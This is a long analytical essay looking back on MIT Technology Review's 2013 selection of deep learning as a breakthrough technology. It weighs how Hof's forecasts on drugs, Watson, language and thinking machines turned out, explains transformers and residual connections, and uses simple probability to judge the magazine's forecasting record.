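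A good record in phase 1 is limited evidence that AI drugs will succeed, because most failures come later. According to the FDA, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3. At these rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials succeed. If every AI drug passed phase 1 and then did no better than average, the number would rise only to between 8 and 10. Showing that a drug works is harder than passing phase 1, and there is still little evidence that AI helps with that.

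Hof's "nearer term" was too optimistic for any drug a patient could take, though developing a drug can take up to 15 years, so one begun when the article appeared in 2013 might not be finished by December 2026.

### Factories, illness and traffic

Peter Lee of Microsoft suggested three more possible uses. The first was machine vision for industrial inspection and robot guidance, where he described the research as early. In 2017 Cognex, a large maker of factory cameras, bought a Swiss company whose deep learning software finds scratches and other defects that are hard to describe in rules. Robots took longer. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, a warehouse robot that uses cameras and a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items the company stores. Lee was right, though grasping objects turned out to require touch as well as vision.

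Lee also imagined personal sensors that would predict medical problems. The nearest thing in wide use is the smart watch, another of the magazine's picks for 2013. In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of high blood pressure in 30 days of readings from the optical heart sensor. The feature is useful because many people with high blood pressure don't know they have it, but it detects a condition the wearer already has and misses many cases. Predicting an illness is harder, and consumer devices mostly don't attempt it.

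The third idea was a city full of sensors whose data would predict traffic jams. Google Maps does predict them, but mostly using data from drivers' phones, so cities didn't have to install the sensors that Lee had pictured. In 2020 Google and DeepMind described a neural network that treats neighbouring stretches of road as a connected graph, and said it had made estimated arrival times up to 50 percent more accurate in some cities.

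### Watson and Kurzweil's plan for language

Hof's example of existing machine intelligence was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He wrote that it "uses some deep-learning techniques," which was probably a mistake. *Building Watson* (2010), by David Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM, describes more than 100 techniques for analysing a question, searching for candidate answers and scoring the evidence for each. A fairly simple statistical model then weighed the scores. IBM called the design DeepQA, but "deep" referred to the analysis of language, not to layers in a neural network. IBM did add deep learning to products under the Watson name, mostly later.

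Hof also reported that IBM was training Watson to help doctors, but the effort went badly. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and in 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the main assets of its health business. Treating cancer is a different problem from winning *Jeopardy!*, where each clue has one right answer, usually somewhere in an encyclopedia. A patient's records are incomplete, and experts may disagree about the treatment.

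Kurzweil admired Watson and wanted to build a more flexible version. He planned for software to turn each sentence into a graph of its meaning, with ideas as points and the relations between them as lines. The software would then draw on the Knowledge Graph, Google's catalogue of about 700 million people, places and topics and the billions of relations between them. Deep learning would handle the "soft boundaries and ambiguities" that a graph can't represent well. Kurzweil still had the same aim a year later, when *Meet Google's futurist-in-chief* (2014) quoted his hope that "you'd be able to dialog with your search engine" and give it complex tasks.

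People can now do that, but the systems they use have no hand-designed graph of meanings at their centre. A large language model picks up meanings from its training in predicting the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word). If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, the training program charges it a penalty of

$$-\ln p$$

and adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." A model that gave "Ottawa" a probability of 0.1 pays 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 pays 0.1. Grammar lowers the penalty, because it rules out most words, but only the fact about Canada lowers it that far. Over billions of sentences the weights come to hold much of what Kurzweil meant to store in a catalogue, along with the ambiguities that a catalogue leaves out.

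A model's weights store facts less reliably than a catalogue does. The model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, and developers now often connect it to a search engine or database so that it can look facts up. This brings back part of Kurzweil's design as an addition to the model.

Kurzweil's "cybernetic friend" sounded more like science fiction than any other forecast in the article, but it came very close to coming true. It was to be software that would listen to a person's phone calls, read their e-mail and tell them things before they asked. Since 2023 Google's chatbot has been able to read a user's Gmail, with permission, and in September 2025 OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature that prepares a morning briefing from past chats and, if the user allows it, from e-mail and calendar. Pichai said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had reached a billion users. Few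 of them have given it access to everything Kurzweil listed, but the remaining obstacles are mostly trust and reliability.

### More breakthroughs, and machines that think

Hof's first caution was that extending deep learning beyond speech and images would take "more conceptual and software breakthroughs" and many advances in processing power. He was right about language, but his own article described an exception, since Hinton's students had won the Merck contest without either.

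One breakthrough, residual connections, dealt with the fading corrections that had made deep networks hard to train. The Microsoft network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest used these connections, which add a layer's input $x$ to its output $f(x)$. Each layer then multiplies the correction passing back through it by $1 + f'(x)$ instead of $f'(x)$. If $f'(x)$ is 0.1 in every layer, ten ordinary layers shrink the correction to a ten-billionth of its size, while ten residual layers multiply it by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. The winning network had 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

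The transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), did the most for language. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, so information about the first word had to survive every later step. A transformer connects each word directly to the others. It computes three lists of numbers for every word, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update one word, it compares that word's query with the key of each word $j$ and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

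$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. The result is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by their shares $a_j$. In "The waiter dropped the plate because it was wet," the network has to connect "it" with "plate." If the scaled comparison gives 2 for "plate" and 0 for "waiter," and we ignore the other words, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The new description of "it" therefore comes mostly from "plate." Training sets the weights that produce the three lists, so nobody has to write rules about pronouns.

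Because a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, it also makes much better use of graphics chips. This let developers train models with far more computing power. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took several hundred thousand times as much arithmetic as training AlexNet. Since 2024 developers have rewarded models for reaching correct answers after working through a problem in steps, which has greatly improved the models' mathematics and programming.

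Hinton said in 2012 that the approach would improve with bigger and faster machines, which fits quite well with Hof's caution. Backpropagation still trains these networks, as it did in the 1980s, and the new designs are valuable in large part because they kept improving as they grew.

The second caution was that "machines we all agree can think for themselves" were years or perhaps decades away, "if ever." Probably only universal agreement within a year or two that such machines existed would have proved this wrong. MIT Technology Review was no bolder in its review of 2014, which called software close to human intelligence "far off."

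Machines have since done things that would have seemed like good evidence of thinking in 2013. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that no human mathematician had proved since it was posed in 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, so whether machines think "for themselves" is still arguable.

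People still disagree about whether such systems think. Some of the disagreement is about what the systems can do. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that models trained to reason in steps failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution or needed longer answers than the models could give. Better models can settle disputes like this one, but they can't settle the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that a program could give perfect answers in Chinese by following rules about symbols and still understand nothing. If Searle was right, no answer a machine gives could show that it thinks, however hard the question. Many philosophers reject his argument, but Hof's condition was that everyone agree, and that hasn't been met.

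## How the choice was later cited and how the list as a whole has fared

Several of Hof's forecasts came true, but later writers who mentioned the magazine's choice rarely asked whether it had been a good forecast. They mostly cited it as evidence that deep learning was important. To judge it as a forecast, we also have to look at the magazine's other picks, many of which did badly.

### Citations since 2013

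Hines reproduced the list on a computing research blog three days after the magazine published it. In June, the data science blogger Swanstrom (2013) introduced deep learning as a new term and listed four recent mentions of it: the magazine's choice, Markoff's November report, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, and a claim by Jeremy Howard, chief scientist at Kaggle, that deep learning was the biggest data science breakthrough of the decade. At least three of these mentions are not independent of one another, because Kaggle had run the Merck contest and both Markoff and Hof had used its result as evidence.

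Pontin cited the choice in a February 2015 letter introducing that year's list for MIT Technology Review. He used it to illustrate how progress in one field can help another, since AI might make wind and solar power more efficient by improving predictions. He also admitted that "our predictions are not always right." For example, the editors had expected social media to merge with broadcasts on the television screen (Social TV, 2010), but viewers posted from their phones instead. More often, he thought, the magazine was just early. It had listed cancer genomics in 2011, when sequencing a patient's healthy and cancerous tissue cost $30,000, and by 2015 sequencing a genome could cost as little as $1,000. "We prefer to be early than late," he wrote. That preference is reasonable for a magazine, but because the predictions have no deadlines, almost any failed pick can be described as early.

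Yuxi Li made the most ambitious use of the choice in surveys of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Li noted that the magazine had listed deep learning in 2013 and reinforcement learning in 2017, described deep learning's success between those years, and expected that "2018 for reinforcement learning would be 2010 for deep learning." In a later survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li cited the precedent again and said it was probably time to "nurture, educate and lead the market."

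The list gives this argument weak support. The argument relies on one precedent, which Li could choose because deep learning had already succeeded. The dates don't match either. Deep learning made the list in 2013, three years after 2010, while reinforcement learning made it in 2017, a year before 2018. If a place on the list marked the same stage for both, 2018 for reinforcement learning would correspond to 2014 for deep learning.

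Li's forecast has held up well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT on people's ratings in 2022, and since 2024 reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has improved language models. But Li had better reasons for optimism than the magazine's list, including the argument that reinforcement learning is a more general approach to learning and decision-making.

Other AI picks show that a place on the list doesn't guarantee success. In *Tales of power and responsibility*, his introduction to that year's list, Lichfield (2018) counted eight earlier AI picks. Two dated from 2008 and 2009, and the other six began with deep learning in 2013. Those six included neuromorphic chips (computer chips modelled on the brain), robots that teach each other, and self-driving trucks, none of which came close to deep learning's success over the following years. Lichfield was describing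 a trend in the magazine's choices and didn't say which had turned out well. Like Li, he credited deep learning with great influence by 2018, but neither of them called the magazine prescient for picking it.

### Funk's count of earlier picks

The most systematic check of the magazine's record covers older lists. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, took the 40 technologies that the editors picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 (there was no list in 2002) and looked up the size of each one's market, mostly for 2015:

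| Market size | Picks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10–50 billion | 3 | Power grid control, biometrics, distributed storage |
| $100 million–$10 billion | 15 | Natural language processing, personal genomics |
| Under $100 million | 14 | Quantum wires, cell-phone viruses |
| No usable data | 7 | Universal translation, Bayesian machine learning |

Four of the 40 technologies, or 10 percent, had passed $10 billion after 10 to 14 years. The share is 12 percent if the seven without data are left out. Funk also named eight technologies that had passed $10 billion without making the list, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

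The figures are rough, because Funk found them with Google, mostly in summaries of reports by market research companies, and had to decide what each pick meant. For example, he searched for "big data" instead of "data mining," and the only pick above $100 billion depends on that substitution. He also included wearable computing, a $13.8 billion market in 2015, among eight technologies that had never been on the list, which is at least partly wrong because the editors had picked smart watches in 2013.

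Market size is also a debatable measure of success. Funk defended it by pointing to the magazine's early promise of technologies with "a profound impact on the economy and on how we live and work." He said the magazine still used that definition, but in 2013 the editors used the broader one about giving people powerful new ways to use technology. A cheap vaccine could meet either definition without ever having a $10 billion market.

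The assessment also depends on when the picks are judged. Natural language processing, a pick from 2001, had a market of $1–5 billion when Funk assessed it, and software that handles ordinary language now has more than a billion users. Universal translation, a pick from 2004 that Funk found too vague to measure, is now a free feature on most phones. Funk anticipated this objection and argued that a forecast that takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true is little help to someone deciding what to fund or study today. That is a fair standard for funders, though a strict one for basic research.

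Funk blamed the poor record on the editors' sources. The early lists named leading university researchers, and many picks, such as glycomics and metabolomics, sounded more like academic disciplines than products. He thought the editors should have looked for products that were becoming practical through rapid improvements in chips, memory and internet connections. The four technologies he counted as large successes had all benefited from such improvements.

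Deep learning fits both halves of this explanation. It sounds like an academic discipline and was one for decades, but it became practical when graphics chips got fast enough and the internet supplied millions of photographs, which is the pattern Funk recommended watching for. By 2013 the magazine was also relying on different people, at least for this pick, since everyone Hof quoted worked at a company. The 10 percent rate is the best available starting point for judging the 2013 list, but it may therefore be too low.

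### The other nine picks of 2013

The other 2013 picks did better than Funk's count would lead us to expect:

| Pick | What the editors featured | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary social media | Snapchat | Hundreds of millions of users, and larger rivals copied it |
| Smart watches | Pebble | Common, but Pebble's maker closed in 2016 |
| Additive manufacturing | Printed fuel nozzles for jet engines | In airliners since 2016 |
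| Prenatal DNA sequencing | Reading a fetus's genome from the mother's blood | Blood tests for a few conditions are routine, whole genomes are not |
| Big data from cheap phones | Tracking the spread of disease | Useful in research and public health |
| Supergrids | A circuit breaker for direct current | Some direct-current grids, no continental one |
| Baxter | A factory robot safe to work beside | Maker closed in 2018, rivals grew |
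| Ultra-efficient solar power | A design to double panels' efficiency | No such panel on sale |
| Memory implants | Chips to restore lost memories | Small experiments in people |

The first four are in wide use in some form, so about half of the ten succeeded if we include deep learning. Deep learning and smart watches have also passed Funk's stricter test of $10 billion, as has 3-D printing by most industry estimates. That makes three of the ten, although these picks have had 13 years and Funk's newest had only ten years.

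Baxter is the clearest commercial failure. Its maker, Rethink Robotics of Boston, had raised nearly $150 million by the time it shut down on 3 October 2018 (Crowe, 2018, *Rethink Robotics closes its doors*). But the idea behind Baxter was sound. According to *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the Danish company Universal Robots had revenue of nearly $250 million from the same kind of product, a small, slow robot arm that stops when it touches a person. Universal's best-known model had been around since 2008, so the editors had picked the newcomer over a working rival. Rethink sold its patents to a former distributor, and its name later reappeared, as ASME's *Rethink Robotics Returns* describes.

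Whether Baxter counts as a miss depends on whether the editors were endorsing the robot itself or its purpose. Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, proposed that the magazine settle this in advance by stating the purpose each pick is meant to serve. One of their examples is Project Loon, a 2015 pick meant to bring internet access to remote areas with balloons. Google shut it down in 2021, but Starlink's satellites now provide that access. Solar power, on the 2013 list, is a similar case. It has spread enormously because ordinary silicon panels became cheap, without the design the editors featured.

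Duarte and Zhang wanted the magazine to examine its failures, including whether the editors had followed hype or overestimated drugs that did well in early trials. They did not want it to pick only winners. The magazine had reassessed its first list a few years earlier, but they thought it hadn't drawn lessons for later lists. By January 2026 the magazine had published 25 lists with 250 picks. That month it published an opinion article by Fábio Duarte on why some picks fail and how to rescue them. The article grew out of a course Duarte taught with James Scott, according to *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's urban planning department (DUSP).

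The editors have at least brought back a time frame. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026) presents its picks as likely to bring the biggest changes to our lives "in the year ahead." A one-year limit makes failed picks easier to spot, but it would have been a bad rule for 2013, because deep learning had changed few people's lives by April 2014.

### McKinsey's list of the same spring

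A month after the magazine's list came out, the consulting company McKinsey published a rival list of the 12 technologies its researchers expected to be the most disruptive over the next decade. Deep learning wasn't one of them. The closest entry was "the automation of knowledge work," such as writing, analysis and programming. Several other entries overlapped with the magazine's picks, including advanced robotics, 3-D printing, genomics, and wind and solar energy.

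MIT Technology Review's *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies* called the McKinsey list well done and explained that the two lists differed mainly because the magazine picked specific technologies, while McKinsey included broad trends such as the mobile internet and the cloud. The cloud and the "Internet of things", which McKinsey also listed, are among the eight large markets that Funk said the magazine had missed. But Funk dates the cloud to 2006 and the Internet of things to 2008 or 2009, so both were already several years old when McKinsey listed them in 2013.

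McKinsey's phrase was probably the more useful warning for someone planning a career in 2013, because it identified the kind of work that would change, which Hof's list of applications barely touched. It was also the safer forecast, because it would come true whichever method did the automating. The magazine had named a method when other approaches to AI still looked plausible, including the hand-built graph of meanings that Kurzweil wanted. But McKinsey set a ten-year deadline, which passed in 2023, only months after the release of ChatGPT, and much of the automation came later. In early 2026 the magazine reported that coding agents let people make software with almost no knowledge of programming.

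### How much one success proves

The magazine's 2026 issue also contains an interview with Al Jean, a longtime producer of *The Simpsons*, about the show's reputation for predicting the future. Jean explained, "It's cherry-picking—there are 35 years of material." Praising the magazine for choosing deep learning has the same problem, because we look at the 2013 list knowing that it contains a famous success.

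Suppose that each pick has a one-in-ten chance of great success, close to Funk's rate, and that the picks succeed or fail independently. All ten fail with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

If nine out of ten picks are wrong on average, the list will still include at least one correct pick that the magazine can boast about in about two years out of three.

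Deep learning is a much bigger success than most, so a rate of one in ten may be too generous. Only one of Funk's 40 picks had passed $100 billion. At that rate, a list of ten has about a 22 percent chance of including a success that large. Over 25 lists, the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent, so the editors were almost certain to look foresighted in some year.

We can also ask how well a single success separates good editors from ordinary ones. Imagine that good editors are right about 30 percent of their picks and ordinary ones about 10 percent. The good editors will have at least one success on 97 percent of their lists, compared with 65 percent for the others. If we started out thinking that the two were equally likely, learning that a list contained a success should make us only about 60 percent confident that good editors had chosen it:

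$$\frac{0.97}{0.97 + 0.65} \approx 0.60.$$

The rest of the list is better evidence of the editors' skill. Good editors would get exactly three successes out of ten about 27 percent of the time, and ordinary editors about 6 percent. If three is the right count for 2013, our confidence that the editors are good should rise from 50 to about 82 percent. That is probably too high, since people look back at 2013 more than at other years because deep learning was on the list, and 3-D printing only just qualifies as a success. Even so, smart watches and 3-D printing raise our confidence more than deep learning could alone.

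These calculations assume that a 10 percent success rate is ordinary, which may not be true. Thousands of technologies were in development in 2013, and most of them never became large businesses. If someone choosing among them at random would be right one time in a hundred, then editors who are right one time in ten are very good at their job. Funk compared the magazine's record with a 1967 set of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, more than 40 percent of which came true. But a different researcher had scored those forecasts by a different standard, and they covered the next 33 years.

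The calculations also give every failure and every success equal weight. Funk wrote that companies with forecasts as bad as the magazine's, if they acted on them, "would probably have experienced severe financial problems." That's true of a manufacturer that builds a factory for every pick, but less true of a venture capital fund, which expects most of its investments to fail. If a fund put $1 million into each of ten technologies, lost nine of the stakes and made 50 times its money on the tenth, it would turn $10 million into $50 million. However, a reader in April 2013 would have had trouble making that bet on deep learning, because Google had bought Hinton's startup the month before.
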